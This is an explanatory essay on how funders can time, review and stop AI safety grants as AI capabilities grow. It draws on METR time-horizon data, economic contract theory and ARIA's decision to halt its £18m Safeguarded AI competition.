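# How to fund AI safety research when AI capabilities change faster than a grant runs

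## The grant cycle and the pace of AI

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or aims that their makers never intended. AI companies pay for some of it. Much of the rest depends on grants, which government bodies or private donors give to research teams for a stated project over a stated period. A grant is planned years ahead, but both the research tools and the AI systems being studied can change several times before the project ends. A funder therefore has to decide how long to promise money, how often to review a project, and when to stop one that is no longer useful.

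### From call to final report

The grant cycle begins when a funder opens a call for proposals, which sets the topic, the budget, the rules on who may apply and usually a deadline. Applicants write a proposal with a research question, a method, a timetable and a list of costs. The funder's staff check it and send it to outside experts for review. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American government funder of basic science outside medicine, reviewers judge the quality of the research and its likely benefit to society. NSF staff are not bound by the reviews and may also consider whether a project would build capacity in a new field or add a different approach to a question that other grantees already study.

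After a funder approves a grant, it and the university still have to sign a contract on spending, reporting and ownership of results. The lead researcher then advertises posts, and the people hired may need to give notice elsewhere or wait for a visa. Once the research begins, the team submits progress reports, often yearly, and a final report when the money ends. Throughout, the team works from a plan it wrote before the application deadline, so the plan is already months old when the project starts.

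Funders keep their best records on time to award, the time from the application deadline to a decision the applicant can rely on, though they measure it differently. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* reports an average of 6.49 months from receipt of a complete proposal in fiscal year 2025, up from 5.87 the year before. The share of proposals answered within 182 days fell from 66% to 55%.

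UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils, runs applicant-led calls, where researchers choose the topic, and targeted calls, where UKRI does. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) gives 2025–26 medians of 195 days for applicant-led calls and 127 days for targeted ones. Wonkhe's *UKRI’s new strategy* attributes the figures to UKRI's objectives document and gives them as the time from application to decision. The council that funds engineering and physical sciences promises in UKRI's *Our service standards* to tell 90% of applicants the outcome within 26 weeks, or 182 days. Across UKRI, the applicant-led median means that more than half of those bids took longer than 182 days.

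The wait is partly due to the number of applications. UKRI assessed 28,866 applications in 2023–24 for competitive grants that averaged about £0.5m (National Audit Office, 2025). It wants to at least halve processing times by 2031. One of the reasons it gives for changing how it assesses applications is generative AI, which can help to write and review them.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, makes larger awards, averaging €2.9m up to the end of 2024, with a success rate of 16.4%, according to EU Monitor. Some of its calls have two stages: applicants first send an outline, and only those with the better outlines write a full proposal. IGLO (2026), a network of research liaison offices in Brussels, reports that the "time to grant" for these calls will fall from 17 to 14 months under the 2026–27 work programme. That period ends when the grant agreement is signed, so it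 includes more of the process than the American and British figures do.

| Funder | What the figure counts | Figure | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Mean, complete proposal to decision, fiscal year 2025 | 6.49 months | 6 months |
| UKRI, applicant-led | Median, application to decision, 2025–26 | 195 days (6.4 months) | 90 days by 2030–31 |
| UKRI, targeted | Median, application to decision, 2025–26 | 127 days (4.2 months) | 60 days by 2030–31 |
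| Horizon Europe, two-stage | Whole process up to the grant agreement | 17 months | 14 months in 2026–27 |

Project length varies by scheme within each of these funders. Three years is common for a project grant, and the arithmetic later in this section is based on that figure as an assumption, not an official average.

### Who pays, and what they can adjust

Grant councils such as the NSF and UKRI mainly award fixed grants after peer review, and they usually leave the plan unchanged after the award. Horizon Europe works in much the same way. A programme-manager agency instead appoints one expert who designs a programme, picks the projects and can change or end them. The US defence research agency DARPA is the model, with ARPA-E as its counterpart for energy and ARIA as a British version. Philanthropic funds spend private money and set their own rules for decisions and renewal.

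All of these funders decide, deliberately or not, on commitment length, milestone reviews and kill criteria. Commitment length is the period for which the funder has promised money, regardless of any reviews along the way. A milestone review is a scheduled check against agreed targets, and further money or a change of plan may depend on it. If missing a target puts the project's continuation in question, that target is a go/no-go milestone. A kill criterion is a condition, stated in advance, under which the funder stops a project or a whole competition. ARIA halted an £18m competition because AI had advanced.

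A funder can combine these. A five-year promise with a yearly go/no-go milestone is very different from five years of money and a final report, although a list of awards would show both as five-year grants. Even the councils are shifting a little. Times Higher Education reported that UKRI plans to use more review stages to find out "whether continued support remains the best use of public money".

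### How METR measures the pace

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. It rates AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves, by the length of task they can finish. Length here means the time a human expert would need, though an agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

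METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the others it relies on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form:

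P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve hides variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

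METR estimates the doubling time by comparing the horizons of the best models with their release dates. In March 2025 it found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the recent trend. The new doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), and 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, because the old collection had given 165 days for the period since 2023. METR calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

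*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements of skills relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that this November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

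The kind of task tested is the main limit on how much weight a funder can put on these numbers. METR's standard collection consists mostly of self-contained software problems that a computer can mark automatically. The human experts were new to them, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours; someone who knows the project would need less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at quite different levels. It also found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it.

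Research needs much of what these tasks leave out. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is ordinary work for a safety researcher, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements about evaluation design don't fit together easily. By either account, AI is well behind its coding record on this kind of work, though by the second it is catching up.

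The technology writer Naam (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The comparison partly tests the extrapolations, which other people built by converting scores from a different index into METR's units. Still, AI agents will probably take over messy research work later than a funder would expect from the METR chart.

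Horizon estimates are also statistically uncertain, especially for the strongest models, because so few tasks are long enough to test them. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January collection, only 5 had measured human times. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more for the strongest models. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

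The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this bias remains untested. The doubling time is also more useful than the horizons for setting review dates.

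Cotra's post also shows how quickly a careful forecast can become outdated. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. Those 50 days are shorter than any of the decision times in the table above.

### Forty-two months in doublings

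A team that waits six months for a decision on a three-year grant will submit its final report at least 42 months after the application deadline. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(42/*d*) over those 42 months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 42 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6 | 64-fold |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023 | 9.8 | about 870-fold |
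| 3.6 months | Midpoint of the two recent estimates | 11.7 | about 3,250-fold |
| 2.9 months | METR, models since 2024 | 14.4 | about 21,000-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time produce huge differences in the last column. The confidence interval for the 4.3-month estimate alone runs from about 250-fold to about 4,000-fold growth. From Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, 64-fold growth would give a horizon of 19 working weeks, and 3,250-fold growth nearly 20 working years. No one can test an AI agent on a 20-year task, so the larger figures are best read as a sign that the technology will be very different when the plan is carried out, not as a forecast of what it will do.

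The time horizon measures which tasks an AI agent can complete. The value of research depends on other things, so six doublings do not mean that a safety project has lost 98% of its worth. The time horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

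Funders should worry about AI progress overtaking a project. This happens when general-purpose AI can produce the project's planned result, or when newer systems have replaced what it studies. The change tends to be sudden, and its timing depends on how far the project's hardest step is beyond current AI. Before then, progress may even help, since the team can use better models for coding and data analysis.

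AI progress during a grant affects the value of some projects much more than others. A three-year project to write a program that finds security flaws in code competes with AI models at the skill that METR sees growing fastest. A catalogue of one chatbot's quirks may be of only historical interest by the time it is published. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims could become more valuable, because stronger models make hidden aims more dangerous, but only if the method still works on those models. That is hard to check when a funder assesses the application, because those models do not exist yet.

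### Three things that "faster" can mean

Faster funding decisions help, up to a point. If UKRI meets its target for applicant-led calls, it will save 105 days, or 0.8 of a doubling at 131 days per doubling. In the 42-month example, cutting the wait from six months to one would still leave 37 months between application and final report. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 10.3 doublings instead of 11.7.

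A funder can also redirect sooner by changing or ending work that is already under way. Suppose the same project has a yearly milestone review that can change or end the work. The plan is 18 months old at the first review, or 5 doublings at the 3.6-month rate, and no later version goes more than 12 months without review. On this measure, a yearly review helps far more than a quick decision. But reviews take up researchers' time, and good people may not accept a job that could end in a year.

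A funder can also keep up with AI by picking work that stays useful as AI improves, such as a method that researchers can apply to new models, or a question that a stronger model will not answer by itself. This takes judgment about where AI is heading, which a fast award process does not provide. A council that needs 195 days to make an award can choose projects that stay useful for longer than those chosen by a fund that answers within a week.

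## The theory of committing, reviewing and stopping

A yearly review lets a funder correct a project's plan, but it also makes the researchers aware that their jobs may end in a year. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in managers and start-up founders. Two of their models apply reasonably well to grants, although neither includes tools that improve during the project.

### Why exploration needs patience

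Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an employer and a worker over two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a familiar method, try a new one, or slack off. Both sides know the familiar method's chance of success, p. Nobody knows the new method's chance, and at first it looks worse: its expected value, q, is below p. One success with the new method raises that estimate to r, which is above p. To explore is to try the new method first, keep it if it works and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't. If effort costs nothing, exploring brings more successes on average when

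q + q × r + (1 − q) × p > 2p

The left side adds the chance of success in the first period to the chance of success in the second, counting both the case where the first period went well and the case where it went badly. The right side is the same sum when the familiar method is used in both periods.

Manso illustrates the model with p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and r = 0.7. With those numbers, exploring yields 0.86 successes on average over two periods and the familiar method yields 1, so exploring is worthwhile only if the worker has longer to use what the first trial revealed. If the worker decides once, after the first period, and then sticks with that choice, it takes five periods for exploring to do better, with 2.54 successes in total against 2.5. The length of the commitment therefore matters even to a researcher with no fear of failure, because the safe project may be the better choice on a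 short grant.

The employer also can't see which method the worker uses, only the results. A bonus for early success would push the worker towards the familiar method, which succeeds more often at first. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for early success alone and rewards success in the second period instead. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the employer may have to pay for early failure, because it is then a better sign than early success that the worker tried the new method.

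Bank of America tried something like this when it tested new services in 25 branches and gave the team a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. Manso quotes the team leader's explanation, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

The promise has to be long-term. Manso proves that a string of one-period contracts always does worse at encouraging exploration than one long contract, and sometimes can't encourage it at all. With the numbers above, one-period contracts work only if the new method takes less than about 28% as much effort as the familiar one, and new methods usually take more effort than familiar ones.

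The threat of dismissal discourages slacking, but it also makes the familiar method more attractive. If workers are mainly tempted to play safe, the employer should promise to keep some people it would later prefer to drop. Workers also need feedback, because they can't decide whether to switch methods without knowing how the first trial went. A milestone review can therefore help exploration by informing researchers, but it can do harm if it mainly threatens them.

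Some evidence supports the model. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. He also cites his work with colleagues, which found that patient funding had a similar effect among academic life scientists.

Unlike Manso's contracts, grants rarely carry bonuses; the researcher's reward is the next grant. A more important difference for AI safety is the reason for stopping. In Manso's model, failure is evidence about what the worker did, but when a new AI model overtakes a project, it doesn't show that the researchers chose badly or worked too little. A funder could stop such a project without discouraging exploration, as long as researchers believe the stated reason and can afford the interruption. A kill criterion written in advance helps make the reason believable. Severance pay helps researchers afford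 the interruption, and Manso finds that it has a role when the employer dismisses people after an early failure. The equivalent in a grant might be six months' salary after the project ends.

### The financial guillotine

Manso designs the best contract for a single project, but funders usually set one policy for everything they support, and that policy affects which projects they are willing to start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, study which projects investors choose to start when they can stop halfway and when they have committed to continue.

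Suppose the first year of a project costs £100,000 and the rest costs £400,000. If the first year goes well, which has a 30% chance, the finished work will be worth £1.2m. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. A funder that must promise the full £500,000 at the start shouldn't fund the project, because its expected value is only £360,000. Being able to stop after a bad first year reduces the funder's expected spending by £280,000, to £220,000, without changing the expected value, so the project becomes worth funding.

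The option to stop is worth most for projects that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call more experimental, meaning that their expected value is much higher after a good first stage than after a bad one. A project can be risky without being experimental in this sense. A five-year attempt at a theorem may be very unlikely to succeed, but if nobody can tell after one year whether it is going well, the right to stop it then is worth little.

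Researchers see stopping differently from funders. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that founders dislike having a project stopped, and show that they will accept worse terms from a patient investor, one who won't stop it. The most experimental projects are the least able to accept those terms. Some projects can start only with a patient investor, and others only with one who is ready to stop them. If founders fear failure enough, every investor may choose to be patient to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental projects. The fear may also reinforce itself, because having a project stopped is more shameful where it rarely happens.

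The two theories can both be right, because Manso explains how boldly people work once they have the money, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain who gets it. If a funder receives bold proposals but its panel turns them down as too risky, a right to stop should help. If applicants send only safe proposals, more stopping will probably make that worse. The evidence on the selection effect is thin. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could cite only two working papers with initial support for it.

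Public and philanthropic funders don't need a profit, so they can be patient where an investor can't. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that governments may have to fund some radical work for this reason. But these funders still have limited budgets. A funder with £5m can start 10 projects like the one above if it always pays the full £500,000, or almost 23 on average if it stops the ones that fail.

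Paying everything at the start also protects a team if the funder runs short of money. In their work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors shift towards less innovative firms when they expect money to be scarce later. Larger payments up front guard against this, but they make the option to stop less valuable.

### Starting now or waiting

A funder can also put off starting. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist with a long calculation should delay buying the computer. The paper took two days to write, according to its own footnote, but the argument is sound. Suppose computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, and a calculation would take N months on today's machine. After a wait of s months, it finishes at

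s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting makes a calculation finish sooner only if it would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26 months, on today's machines. A longer calculation should start once new machines can do it in 26 months. For example, one that would take 41.2 months today should start after a year, and will then finish about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. With that doubling time, the threshold falls from 26 months to 6.2. A 36-month job should then start after 11 months and would finish at month 17. Taken literally, this is an argument against almost every three-year grant.

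It should not be taken literally, because someone who bought a computer in 1999 was stuck with it, whereas a research team can switch to a better AI model when one comes out. If the team in the 36-month example starts at once and keeps upgrading, it finishes at month 12, five months ahead of the team that waited, but it pays 12 months of salaries instead of 6.

AI also speeds up only part of a project. If half the work still depends on people at their present speed, the threshold doubles to 12.4 months. Research also does not necessarily go twice as fast when the time horizon doubles. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct measure of speed. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours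 to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If a whole 12-month project sped up that much, a team could wait five months for the newer model and still finish on time. But the pilot tested only one task, which was a coding task.

The trend may also end. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting argument for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law only extrapolates a past trend and will break down one day.

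*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the question without assuming any rate of progress. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord's main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to know which work will help. Early research may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

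Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord lists working out which direction to take, improving one's own skills or organisation, and bringing in more people and money. Research that needs many steps in sequence also has to start early, because extra staff at the end can't do the steps in parallel. Ord was least sure about the point on sequential research.

When Ord wrote that essay, surveyed experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That leaves less time, but Ord still defends slow work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten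 years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they consider them.

This suggests that AI safety funders should start early on researcher training, new groups, theory that advances one step at a time, and small studies that show which problems are real. Researchers also need to measure current models before companies withdraw them. When METR (2026) revised its time horizons in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer public.

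Delay suits large software tools, long runs of routine experiments and anything tied to the details of one current model. If only part of a project fits this description, the funder can pay for the design and a small trial now and hold back the money for the bulk of the work. The case for delay is weaker when the result has to influence a decision that AI companies or governments will make soon, because a cheaper answer next year would come too late.

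### When AI will overtake a project

The two formulas in the rest of this section are illustrations made for this text, not established results. The first estimates when AI will be able to supply what a project has promised. Let H0 be the time horizon of the best model today, D the doubling time in months, and H* the length of the task that an AI agent would have to complete to deliver the result. After t months the horizon will be H0 × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H* gives

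t = D × log2(H*/H0)

A piece of software might take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks, to build. We set H0 to 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considers reliable to measure. AI's horizon then reaches 160 hours in about 12 months if D is 3.6 months, and in about 23 months if D is 7. The 7-month doubling time is METR's older estimate. The 3.6-month one matches the tenfold yearly growth reported in the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up more of the companies' computing budgets.

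METR's latest horizon for a named model may be below 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported in October 2026 that METR's data included a horizon of 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and none for several newer models. The table also shows the bounds of the 95% interval that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6.

| Starting horizon, H0 | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 months | 14 months | 23 months |
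| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 13 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 18 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 66 hours (high end) | 5 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The count for Opus 4.6 starts at its release in early 2026, so the 12-hour row points to spring 2027 at the fastest rate and spring 2028 at the slowest. At the fastest rate, a funder that opens a call in December 2026 and takes six months to decide would make the award after AI had overtaken the project.

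If the true H* is twice the estimate, the date moves by only one doubling time. An error in D matters much more for long tasks. Three years of one person's work is roughly 5,000 hours. From a 16-hour horizon, AI would reach that length in 30 months if D = 3.6, but in 58 months if D = 7. In the first case, AI overtakes the project before it ends, even if nobody can split the work into smaller pieces.

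The date is also when the chance of success reaches only 50%, which is too low for many uses. Metavert notes that the horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so requiring more reliability delays the date by a fairly constant amount. If the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% one, the delay would be about eight months at D = 3.6. Some measured successes are also false. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

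The formula treats every doubling of human time as equally hard, but Fithian found that this is wrong for short tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty does rise roughly with the logarithm of human time, as the formula requires. The step from 12 hours to 160 is in that range, although few tasks that long exist to test it.

The formula applies only to checkable, software-like outputs. AI companies can train a model on such work because a program can mark the answers. Newsroom America reports that marking is much harder for a task such as choosing a new research direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. H* has no sensible value for a new theory of deception in AI or a training programme for researchers.

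### How often to review

A funder that can't predict when AI will overtake a project has to keep checking. Suppose it holds a milestone review every T months, and each review costs c, including the researchers' time. Reviews then cost c/T a month. Let λ be the chance in any month that AI overtakes the project, and s the project's monthly spending. When it happens, the funder finds out at the next review, on average T/2 months later, and has wasted sT/2 by then. The expected cost per month is

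c/T + λsT/2

Frequent reviews raise the first term and rare ones raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λs))

If a project spends £83,000 a month (about £1m a year), each review costs £20,000, and AI has a 1 in 24 chance each month of overtaking the project, the review interval T is about 3.4 months. That is close to the quarterly reviews ARPA-E uses. Doubling the chance of being overtaken shortens T only to 2.4 months, because the formula takes a square root.

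The interval doesn't need to be exact. The expected cost is about £11,800 a month with reviews every 3.4 months, between £13,000 and £14,000 with reviews every two or six months, and about £22,000 with yearly reviews. Small grants need fewer reviews. At £10,000 a month, with the same review cost and risk, T is almost 10 months.

The constant chance λ suits a funder that has no idea when the change will come. Where the overtaking formula applies, its range of dates is a better guide to when to hold the first review. If the best model has a 16-hour horizon when the project starts, AI should be able to do the 160-hour task 12 to 23 months later, so a review in month two would probably be wasted. But at the high end of the interval for Opus 4.6, AI would have been able to do that task by November 2026, so a funder opening a call in December should first check whether current models can already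 do it.

The review formula leaves out the effect that Manso describes. It assumes that the research is equally good however often the funder threatens to stop it, but frequent threats may push people towards low-risk work. A funder could include that loss in c. If the loss is worth another £20,000 per review, the best interval rises from 3.4 months to 4.8. The £20,000 is a guess, because nobody has measured the loss for AI safety grants.

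The formula also assumes that the funder can reuse every pound it saves by stopping. Often it can't, because staff have notice periods, a university may already have bought the computing time, and a government department may lose whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the financial year. If the funder can recover only half of the monthly spending, the interval again rises to 4.8 months. If it can recover nothing, the only reason to hold a review is to help the researchers change course.

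## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the competition it stopped

In autumn 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, stopped an £18m competition shortly before the application deadline. Its programme director had come to expect general AI progress to provide much of what the winning team would have built. Because ARIA had not yet made an award, it could keep all the money, which it could not have been sure of doing afterwards.

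An Act of Parliament created ARIA to pursue technological breakthroughs, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. According to its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme directors take advice from experts inside and outside the agency and must justify their choice of projects internally. The agency is small, with 47 staff and £110m of research under contract at the end of 2024 (ARIA, 2025).

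### The programme as ARIA designed it

Safeguarded AI was ARIA's second programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59m over four years, with David Dalrymple, a software engineer, as programme director.

In the programme's founding thesis, ARIA's name for the document that sets out its aims, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that existing tests could not establish that an AI system was safe. A model that passes a finite list of questions may still fail on one that nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every situation the system could plausibly meet:

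for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

Here, I is the set of starting conditions that experts consider plausible, C is any one of them, and p is the risk people have agreed to accept. In one of the thesis's examples, an AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

To get such a guarantee for a power grid, for example, engineers would first use AI to help write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. People would check both. Another AI system would then search for a proof that a proposed controller keeps the risk below the limit, and a small, simple program would check the proof. The controller would go into use only if its proof passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its users would not need to trust the AI that designed the controller or found the proof, but they would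 need to trust the model of the grid, because the proof would not cover any type of failure the engineers had left out.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 would build the language and software for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. Technical Area 2, machine learning, would adapt leading AI models to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train controllers that could pass the checks. Technical Area 3 would apply the results to real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

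Dalrymple also hoped that a working example would persuade the main players in AI to agree to use their most powerful systems only behind a gatekeeper. In the thesis, he argued that such an agreement could hold if the approach made advanced AI safe in less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

Theory researchers would start with one or two problems each and might switch every quarter, or even every month, as they learned more. The machine-learning work, by contrast, would go to a single institution as one large effort, so ARIA would have much less room to change its plans after the award.

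### An £18m award, two years in preparation

The planned award was almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA wanted the winner to set up or run a British non-profit with strong computer security, because the techniques could also help people misuse AI. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could create an affiliated non-profit to do so.

In Phase 1, ARIA offered up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, a total of £1m to write full proposals over 3.5 months. Phase 2 was the £18m competition, which was also open to other teams. In its June call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages and evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6m if ARIA made the award.

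| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | ARIA publishes the first thesis |
| August 2024 | ARIA invites expressions of interest and expects to open Phase 1 later that year |
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens |
| 25 June 2025 | Phase 2 opens |
| Shortly before 1 October 2025 | ARIA stops Phase 2 |
| 17 November 2025 | Planned date for telling applicants the result |
| January 2026 to December 2027 | Planned period of the £18m project |

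The time to award would have been short. Applicants would have heard 47 days after the deadline, about a quarter of the NSF's average wait, and ARIA expected to sign a contract within another four weeks, after checks and negotiation. Most of ARIA's delay came before the deadline, which time to award does not measure. ARIA's request for expressions of interest, *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), shows that Phase 1 opened at least three months later than planned. From the first thesis to the planned start of work was 23 months, or 5.3 doublings of AI's time horizon at METR's recent rate.

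ARIA did ask applicants to consider AI progress. They had to explain how they would use AI to speed up their research, measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do on each of the four technical objectives, and forecast how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general AI progress and "assuming no slowdown". A careful applicant could have concluded from this that part of the project was unnecessary, but would have had little reason to say so while bidding for £18m.

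### How ARIA stopped it

ARIA had warned in its April call that it might "choose to fund zero teams" if it lacked confidence in the proposals. That warning was about the quality of the teams, and neither call set a level of AI progress at which the competition would end.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, describes the decision. Dalrymple was responding to a run of four or five models rather than a single surprising result. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations.

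Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that ARIA would more likely than not select no team in the competition. A dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the capabilities it would develop to arrive soon anyway. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the decision on a call.

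Dalrymple admitted that abandoning the selection so close to the deadline had not occurred to him before. ARIA had reserved the right to make no award, and its director already doubted that it would make one, but the competition continued until someone else asked about it. Rowstron had joined ARIA only that June, after 26 years at Microsoft Research. Without that conversation, ARIA might well have asked reviewers to assess proposals it expected to reject.

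METR's published trend alone could not have shown whether Dalrymple's forecast was reasonable. If time horizons grew from GPT-5's level in August 2025 at METR's older doubling time, the best models would reach about 37 hours by the end of 2027, or about a week of one person's work. At the faster rate that METR published after the decision, they would reach about five working weeks. Both figures are far short of two years of work by a research team. Dalrymple had to judge that the team's output would break down into smaller tasks, or that AI companies would train their models for this kind of work for their own reasons.

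Later evidence supports the forecast for software. The programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The test is weaker evidence about whether AI can write a trustworthy mathematical model of a power grid, where mistakes are harder to detect and there is no existing program to check the answer against.

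The winner would also have had to build an institution. Applicants could use up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about governance, security, money and staff. General AI progress may improve proof search, but it does not create a non-profit whose board can refuse to release something dangerous. The institution may have mattered less by then, because keeping a few dangerous tools secure is less useful when similar tools are on general sale. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI off the open market, and it considered that hypothesis falsified.

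ARIA may also have stopped the competition because the applicants were weak. The programme's first thesis listed as an open question whether it would attract strong enough people for this area, and Phase 1 teams could discuss their plans with Dalrymple before the deadline. ARIA attributes the decision to AI progress, and no applicant appears to have published a different account.

### Where the money and people went

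ARIA moved the £18m to Technical Area 1, which covers tooling. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, that the money was meant to widen the tools' scope and speed up delivery. ARIA kept the existing tooling contracts, with the same funding and objectives. By May 2026 it had committed all the funding for tooling but still had some left for applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects lists 22 theory projects, including work on describing uncertainty and on certificates for neural networks.

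Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann had helped to run it since before it began and was present when ARIA stopped the competition, so the programme kept much of the knowledge behind that decision.

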